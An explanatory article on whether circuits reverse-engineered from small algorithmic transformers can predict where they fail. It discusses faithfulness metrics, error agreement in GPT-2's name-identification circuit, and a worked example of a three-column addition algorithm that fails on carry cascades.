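# Predicting where algorithmic transformers fail from their circuits

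## What does it mean to predict a failure from a circuit?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its answers by finding out what its parts do. Some of their most detailed results concern small transformers, which share the basic design of today's large language models but are trained on one narrow task, such as adding numbers, counting symbols or checking whether brackets match. The parts that seem to do the task make up a circuit, and for a number of models researchers have written out, step by step, the procedure they think the circuit follows. Some of these procedures have flaws. If the written procedure accurately describes the circuit, a reader should be able to find the flaw on paper and name inputs that the model will get wrong before anybody tries them.

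The field accepts this standard in principle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. But as *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg et al., 2025) points out, researchers usually test an explanation by predicting what happens when they alter part of the network, and rarely by predicting what the network will do with a new input.

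### What a transformer does with its input

A transformer reads its input as a row of tokens, which are words or word fragments in a language model and usually single digits, letters or brackets in the small models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. In *PatchLens*, a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) stress that each run yields one token, so to write a longer answer the model appends that token to its input and runs again.

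Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head scores the other positions for relevance and brings in a weighted mix of their information. The MLP then processes each position separately. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as expanding the vector, typically to four times its size, applying a non-linear function and shrinking the result back. For the sum 27 + 15, a head might bring the 7 and the 5 to the position where the model must write the last digit, and an MLP might turn that pair into a 2.

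Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens. The initial vector for the digit 3 is the same wherever the 3 appears, so the designer has to supply its position explicitly. The simplest way is to add a position encoding to each token's vector, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains. These encodings are an obvious place to look for failures. If a model learns a separate encoding for each position and its training sequences have at most twenty tokens, training never adjusts the encoding for position forty.

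### Why algorithmic tasks suit the question

In an algorithmic task, a fixed rule determines the correct output from the input. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give counting as a minimal case: the model receives 2 and 5 and must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. They also write out an algorithm that would do it:

1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
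2. Look at the latest token. If the answer has not begun, write a; if the latest token is b, stop.
3. Otherwise write the latest number plus one.

Nothing in these steps refers to length, so a model that carried them out exactly would count correctly over any range. (Zhou and colleagues do not expect perfection even then, since training is noisy and computers store numbers with finite precision.)

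Algorithmic tasks are convenient for studying failure because the right answer is readily available for every input and researchers can generate hard inputs at will. If the inputs are small enough, they can check enormous numbers of cases. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers that convert into exact, readable programs. Its retrained models for the histogram task, which asks how often each symbol occurs, made no errors on 335,922 inputs, while an earlier histogram program and an earlier sorting program each failed on an input of size eight. Researchers can't test a chatbot this way on open-ended questions, because someone has to judge each answer and there is no rule for which questions are hard. However, a finding about a small adding model may not apply to a large general one.

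### From a trained model to an algorithm on paper

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. For transformers, the guesses often start from plots of attention patterns, which show how much weight a head gives to each position. A plot might show a head linking digits in the same column of a sum. This suggests a role for the head, but it is only a correlation, and the model may make little use of the information the head retrieves.

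Researchers find out what a model's output depends on by changing its internal activations. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value from another input, and see how the model's output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They generally prefer values from another, well-chosen input, a method called activation patching. In their example, the experimenter saves the model's activations on the prompt "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The experimenter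 repeats this across layers and positions. For arithmetic, the two prompts could be sums that differ in one digit.

Copying an activation from a spoiled prompt into an intact one tests whether the model needs that activation, while copying from an intact prompt into a spoiled one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the answer. The direction matters, for example, when either of two heads can do a job alone. Spoiling one head then changes nothing, so an experimenter who only spoiled heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

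A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the computation behind a given behaviour. They usually check it by ablating everything else and measuring how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property known as faithfulness. A reconstructed algorithm is a claim, in words or pseudocode, about the steps the model carries out. Researchers have to interpret the circuit to arrive at this algorithm.

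Researchers can also infer a model's algorithm without isolating a full circuit. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. Attention plots showed that a head in the last layer focused on the point where a run of ones starts flipping to zeros. The researchers then altered the partly written output while the model was running. When they corrupted its tokens, the model could still recover the rest of the sequence, but changing the position encoding next to the flipping point disrupted where the flipping began. They inferred that the model works mainly by position: it finds where to stop copying the input, copies up to there, writes a single one and fills the remaining places with zeros.

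All of this evidence comes from particular inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that activation patching doesn't support claims about the model's behaviour outside the set of prompts used. A researcher who predicts an error on another kind of input has to assume that the model uses the same mechanism there, and that assumption can be false.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training inputs, and out-of-distribution if it differs from them systematically. *Tropical Attention* (2025) lists three kinds of out-of-distribution input that matter for algorithmic tasks: inputs longer than any in training, inputs with numerical values outside the training range, and inputs that an adversary has altered to cause errors. Length generalization means succeeding on inputs longer than any in training. Shorter inputs can also be out-of-distribution.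 One failing input in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* was shorter than any ordinary training example, so the paper counts it as a failure at the task but not as evidence of failure within the training range.

Li and colleagues trained models to label bracket sequences, using only examples on which the rules "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested" give the same answer. A model could score perfectly by following either rule, so more testing on similar data could not have shown which one it followed. The out-of-distribution test used sequences that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

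Some hard inputs are uncommon in the training data but not absent from it. One example is a carry cascade, in which a carry passes through two or more neighbouring columns that each sum to nine. With random digits, a column sums to nine one time in ten, so long cascades are rare, but a large training set will contain some. Predicting failure on such a pattern is a weaker test than predicting failure at an unseen length. For the rare pattern, unlike the unseen length, the model has had some training, the researchers may have seen the errors while studying the model, and the mechanism they describe was at work on inputs of the same general kind.

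### Forecasting an error and explaining one

As *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, "prediction" ordinarily means a model's output in machine learning, but in science it means a testable expectation that follows from a hypothesis. An advance prediction, in the scientific sense, states which inputs a model will fail on and is fixed before anyone knows how the model behaves on them. An after-the-fact explanation accounts for a failure that someone has already seen.

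*Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) is a clear case of explaining failures afterwards. It studied models trained on the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd number n by 3n + 1. It compared the models' wrong answers with the right ones, especially the ratio between them, and found that a few patterns accounted for about 90% of the errors. These patterns are informative about the models, but they were derived from the errors, so their fit to those same errors doesn't count as successful prediction. With enough freedom in choosing patterns, one can fit many errors. The patterns would become predictions if someone applied them unchanged to a new model or to inputs nobody had yet run.

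Published accounts do not always make clear whether researchers predicted a failure before they observed it. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), a later version of the binary-number study, reports that the researchers "noticed" constant failures in certain extreme cases and that their analysis lets them "correctly predict" these failures. Both statements may be accurate, but only the researchers' dated notes would show whether they predicted the failures from the algorithm before seeing them.

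### How much a prediction can specify

Suppose a model counts the letter *a* in a string, and researchers conclude that its algorithm counts correctly up to nine and then stays at nine. They could make four forecasts, each stronger than the last. The first is that the model will fail somewhere. The second is that it will fail on strings with ten or more *a*'s. The third is that it will fail on every such string, and therefore on 20% of a test where a fifth of the strings have that many. The fourth is that its wrong answer will always be 9.

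A forecast that a model will fail somewhere is almost certain to be true, so it isn't very informative. Forecasts of overall robustness are more useful, but they don't identify specific failures either. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) compared circuits inside 48 image classifiers and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.88 with the classifiers' accuracy on unfamiliar styles of picture, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ranking helps someone choose a classifier, but it doesn't identify which pictures that classifier will get wrong.

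A prediction that names a class of inputs is riskier, provided that the class is narrow. The prediction "it will fail on longer sums" would very likely have been correct for most adding models before 2023, since Zhou and colleagues report that transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic had shown little or no length generalization. Judging such a prediction requires both the share of inputs in the class that fail and the share of all failures that fall in the class. The second share is not enough alone, because a class containing every input captures every failure.

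*What is my math transformer doing?* (2022) shows that such a rule can predict failures well without revealing much about circuits. One of its models inverts matrices and gets 89.0% of test cases right. The paper predicts failure whenever the matrix has a condition number above 62. The condition number is a standard measure of how much small errors grow when a matrix is inverted. The rule catches 89.8% of failures, wrongly flags only 1% of successes, and is right in 98.0% of cases overall, while always predicting success would be right in 89.0%. But the rule comes from the mathematics of matrices and doesn't require looking inside the model. A circuit should therefore get credit for a prediction only to the extent that it improves on one based on the difficulty of the input alone.

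A predicted failure rate is useful only alongside a prediction of which class of inputs the model will fail on, because the model could fail at the predicted rate, say 20%, but on quite different inputs from those predicted.

A prediction of the exact wrong answer is the hardest kind to get right by luck, at least when many wrong answers are possible. A five-digit sum has tens of thousands of them. A model that labels bracket sequences true or false can give only one wrong answer for each sequence, so predicting that it will fail already predicts what it will answer. Where there are more possibilities, predicting the exact answer can capture errors that one might not expect. For example, the sorting program in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* changed one of the values it was supposed to sort, when one might have guessed that it would only put a value in the wrong place.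 Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that an explanation of a model should account for its particular errors as well as its successes.

### Predictions that need the model's activations

Anyone who has the letter-counting model's algorithm can predict its errors by hand. The matrix rule is similar, since it needs only the input. Li and colleagues examined the internals of their bracket models, but only on familiar sequences, and used what they found to predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones. In all three cases, the prediction can be made before the model runs on any test input.

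Some methods can predict a failure only after the model has run on the input. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) first identify the intermediate quantities that a language model computes when it solves a task correctly. If the task is to say whether an item's price falls between two bounds, one such quantity would be whether the price is above the lower bound. They then run the model on a test input, extract the activations that should hold such a quantity, and patch them into runs on other inputs for which they have already checked the model's answers. If the patched runs reproduce the model's original answer to the test input, the model probably used its usual method there, and its answer is probably right. On unfamiliar inputs, their best method improved AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84% over earlier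 methods. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen error.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) instead runs a circuit on each test input and treats a narrow margin between the candidate answers as a warning of failure. Across 11 combinations of task and model, the median AUC-ROC was 0.894 for circuits that extra training had made more compact, and 0.645 for ordinary circuits with the same number of connections; guessing would give 0.5.

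These results are useful for monitoring a deployed model when nobody has the correct answer. On an algorithmic task they save no work, because researchers can compare the model's output with the correct answer once it has run. The results are also weaker evidence that anyone understands the failure. A high score shows that researchers have found activations related to correctness, but they would still have to try inputs one by one to find a new error. With the counting algorithm that gets stuck at nine, they can write down a failing input immediately.

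## What does a high faithfulness score leave out?

A circuit's faithfulness score measures how much of the model's performance on a set of prompts remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Since the model gets most of those prompts right, a high score is good evidence that the circuit can do the task, but much weaker evidence that it would make the same mistakes as the model. Researchers need it to make those mistakes if they are to use it to predict where the model fails.

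### The standard test case

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. The model is GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task is indirect object identification: after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". A short algorithm does this:

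1. List the names so far.
2. Cross out any name that occurs twice.
3. Write the name that remains.

Wang and colleagues traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that John occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to steer the attention of the name mover heads away from John, and the name movers then copy the name they attend to into the output.

Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a stricter test on 300 prompts. They let the model continue freely and counted any first word other than the correct name as an error. Its accuracy was 79.7%.

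### How the score works

The model's score for a candidate answer is called a logit, and the candidate with the highest logit is its choice. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong candidates, so a negative margin means an error. Normalised faithfulness compares average margins:

F = (circuit margin − empty-circuit margin) / (model margin − empty-circuit margin)

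The empty circuit is the model with every component or connection under study ablated. Subtracting its margin removes the contribution of the replacement values alone. If the average margins are 4 for the model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3.6 for the circuit, F is 0.9. A value above 1 means the circuit favours correct answers more strongly than the model does.

F can go up when a circuit corrects the model's mistakes. Suppose a model has a margin of 4 on 99 prompts and −1 on the other, for an average of 3.95, and the empty circuit's margin is 0. A circuit with a margin of 4 on all 100 prompts has an F of about 1.01. It looks almost perfectly faithful, although it does not reproduce the model's only error.

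Another common measure, KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the circuit and the model assign to every possible next token. It treats the correct token like any other. But researchers still average it over prompts, so rare errors have little effect on the average.

### What replaces the missing parts

The score also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the ablated parts. Mean ablation replaces each activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. For indirect object identification, these prompts use the same template with three different names, so no name repeats. Averaging removes whatever varies between the reference prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that the head is passing on a name. Resample ablation, another name for activation patching, takes the activation from a single prompt, so it also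 keeps what the prompts share but brings in the details of that prompt.

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, uses a constant that training selects to do the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference. Li and Janson point out that replacing a component's value does more than delete information, which is the effect the experimenter wants to study. It can also cause what they call spoofing, where later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive contradictory signals. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation, so most of the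 damage under those two methods came from spoofing.

Researchers have not settled on one procedure for measuring faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same one. The 26-head circuit originally recovered 87% of the model's average margin. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead of whole components, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit specifies, lowered the score. Even under a fixed procedure, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

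The replacement can also determine which parts seem to belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program. At each place in a string, it computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries no useful information except each token's position. The connection looks dispensable under resample ablation, which leaves positions intact because they are the same in every string, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. If the reference prompts are as long as the test prompts, a circuit can therefore score perfectly while leaving out the position signal, which is a likely source of errors on longer inputs.

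Comparing a new circuit's components with those of a trusted circuit does not avoid these problems. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the components of the manual name circuit but had a faithfulness of 0%.

### Do circuits make the model's mistakes?

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang et al., September 2026) tested this directly. It sorted prompts by whether the full model answered correctly and calculated two figures for each circuit. Correct agreement is the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives. If the circuit answers correctly where the model fails, that counts as disagreement.

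GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran four circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right. One was the manual 26-head circuit. The others came from automated methods: ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output hardly changes, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. These were the results under mean ablation:

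| Circuit | Size | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (average of three runs) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With two candidate names, guessing at random would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits matched fewer because they tended to give the correct name where the model did not. The manual circuit corrected about 85% of the model's mistakes. The three automated methods searched for circuits with a low KL divergence from the model's own output, including its mistakes, so their objective did not favour correct answers.

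The gap remained with other kinds of ablation. With optimal ablation, the manual circuit's error agreement was 10.0%. With resample ablation it rose to 40.6%, but correct agreement fell to 91.2%, so some of the extra matches may have occurred because the circuit was working less well.

Averages conceal all this because errors are rare. If e is the model's error rate, then:

total agreement = (1 − e) × correct agreement + e × error agreement

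Zhang and colleagues also used a separate held-out set of 26,000 prompts, on which the model made 225 errors, so e is about 0.87%. The manual circuit's correct agreement was 99.34% and its error agreement was 14.22%, which gives a total of 98.60%. The total would have been 98.48% if the circuit had reproduced none of the errors and 99.35% if it had reproduced all of them.

### What the manual circuit lacked

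To find the source of the missing errors, Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted parts of the circuit to restore. They considered 3,574 candidates, each consisting of one head at one kind of position, such as the end of the sentence, and chose 63 using separate prompts. On the held-out set, these raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by 0.41 percentage points. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, so total agreement rose only from 98.60% to 98.72%. Random additions with a similar structure reached 17.3% to 41.3% error agreement. The loss of correct answers may be somewhat larger than the held-out result suggests, because on a fresh set of 5,200 prompts correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, exceeding the researchers' limit of 0.5 points.

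Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given, such as the bone in "Courtney gave a bone to". This information alters the signal that normally steers attention away from the repeated name. When the researchers inserted only the altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they kept the prompt the same but took the object information from a version of the sentence about a snack, the enlarged circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137. Five first-layer heads have a smaller effect by changing how later heads retrieve the correct name. Inserting that change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

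The experiments don't show which property of the object matters. In another study, Moghadasi and Ghaderi also found that the choice of object can make a large difference. GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of their prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on 7.5% of the rest. Across five randomly generated sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%. Their scoring was stricter, so some of these failures may be continuations other than a name, and not necessarily the same kind of error.

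The three-step algorithm describes well how the model succeeds, but nobody could have predicted either pattern from it. The object plays no part in the algorithm, and following its steps exactly always produces the correct name.

### How far the gap extends

Models tend to make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and a slight disturbance can change which one wins. Some of the gap might therefore come from narrow margins rather than missing mechanisms. To check, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that had almost the same margin. Matching made little difference for the manual name circuit under mean ablation, where agreement was 94.9% on correct answers and 14.8% on errors. For EAP-IG, the gap shrank from 57.4 points to 39.5.

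On multiple-choice science questions, matching on margin mattered more. One circuit for the language model Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of those in the matched pairs, lower than its error agreement of 54.9%. Circuits for another model, Gemma-2 2B, kept gaps of 15 to 21 points on an easier set of questions.

Some circuits reproduce a model's errors about as often as its correct answers. In the docstring task, a small transformer chooses the next argument name from 14 candidates when completing a Python function's documentation. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. A small gap between these rates doesn't always indicate a good circuit. Switching from mean to resample ablation cut the manual docstring circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because agreement on correct answers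 fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

A higher error agreement also doesn't always mean that a circuit has captured more of the mechanism. In the name task, the model errs only by choosing the subject's name, so anything that pushes a circuit towards that name will reproduce some errors. Zhang and colleagues raised error agreement through error-conditioned ablation, which takes the replacement activations from prompts on which the model errs. But when they simply added a constant in favour of the subject's name to the circuit's output, they reproduced at least as many errors while losing about as many correct answers. The 63 restored parts outperform this control, since a constant shift with the same correct agreement, 98.93%, reached an error agreement of only 20.4%. The researchers regard error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

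The rarity of errors in the search examples explains at most part of why automated methods miss them. On a harder set of science questions, Gemma-2 got 38.4% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. In the name task, giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but cut it from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. At the model's natural error rate, the circuit fails to reproduce roughly thirty more correct answers for each additional error it reproduces.

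### When the worse circuit scores higher

Faithfulness might still help in choosing between circuits if it ranked them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on pairs of equal-sized circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, an October study by largely the same group. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts, then used another set to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, right or wrong. For one task, which involves comparing years, they instead counted any valid answer. A pair was misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure.

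The researchers ran four automated methods on four language-model tasks. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of circuits, depending on the method. Across all four methods, it misranked 18.0% of pairs with resample ablation, 27.6% with mean ablation and 41.2% with zero ablation. Many of these mistakes were small. With resample ablation, the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair was on average one to two percentage points worse. The mistakes could be much larger with zero ablation. When Geng and colleagues made circuits for the same four tasks by swapping parts in and out of published ones, the median loss in misranked pairs was 1 point with resample ablation and 14 points with zero ablation.

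They attribute this to ablation changing the inputs to the parts that remain, an effect they call context distortion. A circuit may score well because its parts happen to tolerate the replacement values. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals that the intact model would have supplied to the circuits. With up to fifty attempts per pair, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out ones. This is good evidence that replacement values can decide which circuit scores higher, but it does not provide a ready-made correction.

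The measure of behaviour in this study is itself an average, and it provides little information about errors in the name task. The manual circuit scored 99.00% on that task. With an error rate of just under 1%, the model would make about one mistake on the 100 test prompts. Even the better circuit in a correctly ranked pair may not fail on the same prompts as the model.

### Checking the algorithm step by step

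Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed testing the written algorithm itself. The researcher first defines translations in both directions between the model's activations and the symbols that the algorithm uses. The algorithm then has to satisfy four axioms:

1. Prefix equivalence: after running from the input to any given step, the algorithm is in the same state as the model.
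2. Component equivalence: if a single step starts from the model's own state, it produces the model's next state.
3. Prefix replaceability: substituting the algorithm for the model's parts up to any point leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Component replaceability: substituting one step for the corresponding part of the model leaves the final answer unchanged.

Each condition must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε for inputs from a chosen distribution D. The first, for example, is:

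Pr[translated model state after step i = algorithm's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D

Researchers estimate ε from the share of test inputs that violate the condition.

The axioms about prefixes matter most for prediction, because someone who forecasts an answer on paper has to run the algorithm from start to finish without consulting the model. Small errors can accumulate along the way. If each step is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, the result after i steps is only guaranteed to be wrong on at most i% of them, and that bound is useless after a hundred steps. An appendix to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* shows this by corrupting the first step of an algorithm. The results of checking later steps in isolation did not change, but disagreement about the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%.

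That algorithm came from a small transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test different true/false assignments, and the model outputs yes if any neuron responds strongly enough. The researchers wrote a detailed and a simple description of what the neurons respond to. The detailed one wrongly predicted the pattern of active neurons on up to 18.2% of formulas, and the simple one on up to 30.9%. But the simple one matched the model's final answers better, disagreeing on up to 0.29% of formulas, compared with up to 1.28% for the detailed one.

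These figures are low, but the model is wrong on only 0.24% of its test formulas. A perfect 2-SAT solver would disagree with the model only where the model errs. If the model is equally accurate on the validation formulas, the solver's disagreement would be below the bound for either description, but the solver would predict none of the model's errors. Only the checks on intermediate steps could count against it. When errors are rare, the axioms therefore have the same weakness as total agreement, unless ε is well below the error rate.

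They also require nothing of inputs outside D. Palumbo and colleagues tested on formulas that the model had not seen in training, but these were of the same kind as the training formulas. The code for the algorithm's first step reads exactly ten clauses, so it gives no prediction for a formula with eleven. A researcher could choose longer formulas as D, but would then have to run the model on them to estimate ε, so the result would no longer be an advance prediction. The researchers did go beyond typical inputs in one part of the analysis, where they calculated the least attention that the first layer could give to the right clause in any formula of the permitted format. They found that it always gives that clause most of its attention, except in the first clause, where the remainder goes to a bracket that carries no useful information.

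This kind of test also requires a complete description of the algorithm. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* outlines how to check the name circuit but stops short of a full evaluation, because the published account omits important details, such as how the model combines several heads that do the same job. It also doesn't specify whether the inhibition signal identifies the repeated name by the name itself, by its position or by both. Which of these the signal uses could matter for a sentence with names in unusual places.

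Palumbo and colleagues consider their four axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they sketch two more. The stronger one would require that a compiler could turn the algorithm back into the original transformer, with identical weights. An algorithm that met this standard would match the model on every input and reproduce all of the model's errors. The weaker one would require only the same architecture and number of weights, which would not guarantee the same behaviour. Both are hard to establish in practice, and they left them for future work.

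## Do the circuits of addition models show which sums will fail?

Addition is a better test than the name task of whether a written algorithm can predict a model's errors. The three-step algorithm for the name task makes no errors, so it can't predict any. Researchers have described a small model that adds by a flawed procedure, and a reader can work through that procedure by hand to find sums it gets wrong.

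### An adder that uses three columns at a time

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The model reads a question such as 54321+77779= one character at a time and writes a six-digit answer, starting with zeros if the sum is small. People adding on paper work from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. The model writes from left to right, even though its first digit can depend on a carry that starts in the units column.

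Before each answer digit, the three heads attend to three neighbouring columns of the sum, and they all move one column to the right for the next digit. Quirke and Barez concluded that one head adds the two digits in the answer digit's own column and drops any ten. Another head determines whether the column to the right sums to ten or more, exactly nine, or less than nine. The third head determines whether the column after that sums to ten or more. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and they suggest that the MLP has memorised the right answer digit for each one, although they did not prove this part experimentally.

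Their ablations fit the rest of the account. Ablating the model's activations at the first eleven characters made little difference, so the model computes the answer in the six steps from the equals sign onwards. They measured the effect of each ablation by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct digit, so a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. Ablating the head for the digit's own column raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, or a probability of about 2.5% for the correct digit. Ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, as expected if those heads handle carries.

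Quirke and Barez also wrote the procedure as pseudocode. For each answer digit, it takes these steps:

1. Add the two digits in the column.
2. If the next column to the right sums to ten or more, add one.
3. If that column sums to exactly nine and the column to its right sums to ten or more, add one.
4. Keep only the last digit of the result.

The procedure starts afresh for each digit and remembers nothing from the digits before.

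It gets 45 + 55 right. The units digits sum to ten, the tens digits to nine and the hundreds digits to zero. For the hundreds digit of the answer, step 2 adds nothing because the tens sum to only nine, but step 3 adds one because the units sum to ten. The tens digit is 0, from 9 + 1 = 10, and the units digit is also 0, so the answer is 100.

In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has one more column to cross:

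| Answer digit | Column sum | Next column to the right | Column after that | Carry added | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer is 1000, and the procedure gives 0. The hundreds column produces a carry only because it receives one from the tens, which receive one from the units. To get the thousands digit right, the procedure would need to use the units column, which is one column too far away for it to use.

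In general, the procedure fails on carry cascades, where a column that sums to ten or more has at least two columns summing to nine directly to its left. It can also be used to predict the exact wrong answer, since every digit that misses its carry comes out one too low (or as 9 where it should be 0). For 1445 + 2555, it gives 3000 instead of 4000. Predicting the exact wrong answer is the most demanding of the four kinds of forecast, and here it requires only the two numbers being added.

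Knowing the model's design would not have been enough to find this limit, because adding a head does not necessarily extend the model's reach by a column. Each head covers one column in this model, but when Quirke and Barez trained a version with four heads, two of them attended to the same columns.

### How many sums should fail

The pseudocode also implies a failure rate. The figures below are calculated from the pseudocode, not measured, assuming all digits are random.

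Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to nine and 45 sum to ten or more. The chance that a given column produces a carry and the next two columns to its left both sum to nine is therefore:

0.45 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0045, or 0.45%

In a five-digit sum, this pattern can start in the units, tens or hundreds column. It can't start in two of them at once, because some column would then have to sum both to nine and to ten or more. The total is therefore 3 × 0.45% = 1.35%, or 135 million of the 10 billion possible questions. For models trained on longer numbers, the same rule gives about 3.6% at ten digits and 5.7% at fifteen. (Sums longer than any in training raise a separate problem.)

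The total of 1.35% assumes that the model uses this procedure for every answer digit, but Quirke and Barez do not claim this for the two leading digits, A5 and A4. When the model prepares these digits, its heads do more work at the equals sign than the procedure requires, and in training the loss on them fell faster and further than on the middle digits. They assume that the model has a better method for these two digits, but write that they have not worked out the details. The printed pseudocode covers only five columns and never writes A5.

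If the unknown method handles every cascade, the only remaining errors come from cascades that start in the units column. These occur in 0.45% of sums and first cause an error at the thousands digit, A3. The circuit as described is therefore compatible with any error rate from 0.45% to 1.35%, depending on how many cascades the unknown method handles.

Two years later, in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) measured a failure rate of 12,621 sums per million, or 1.26%, for a one-layer model of the same size. That is close to the upper figure. If the test sums were random, it would suggest that the model's method for the leading digits also handles cascades badly. But the training data contained extra cascades, and the paper does not state whether the test sums did too. The rate alone also does not show that the failing sums were cascades.

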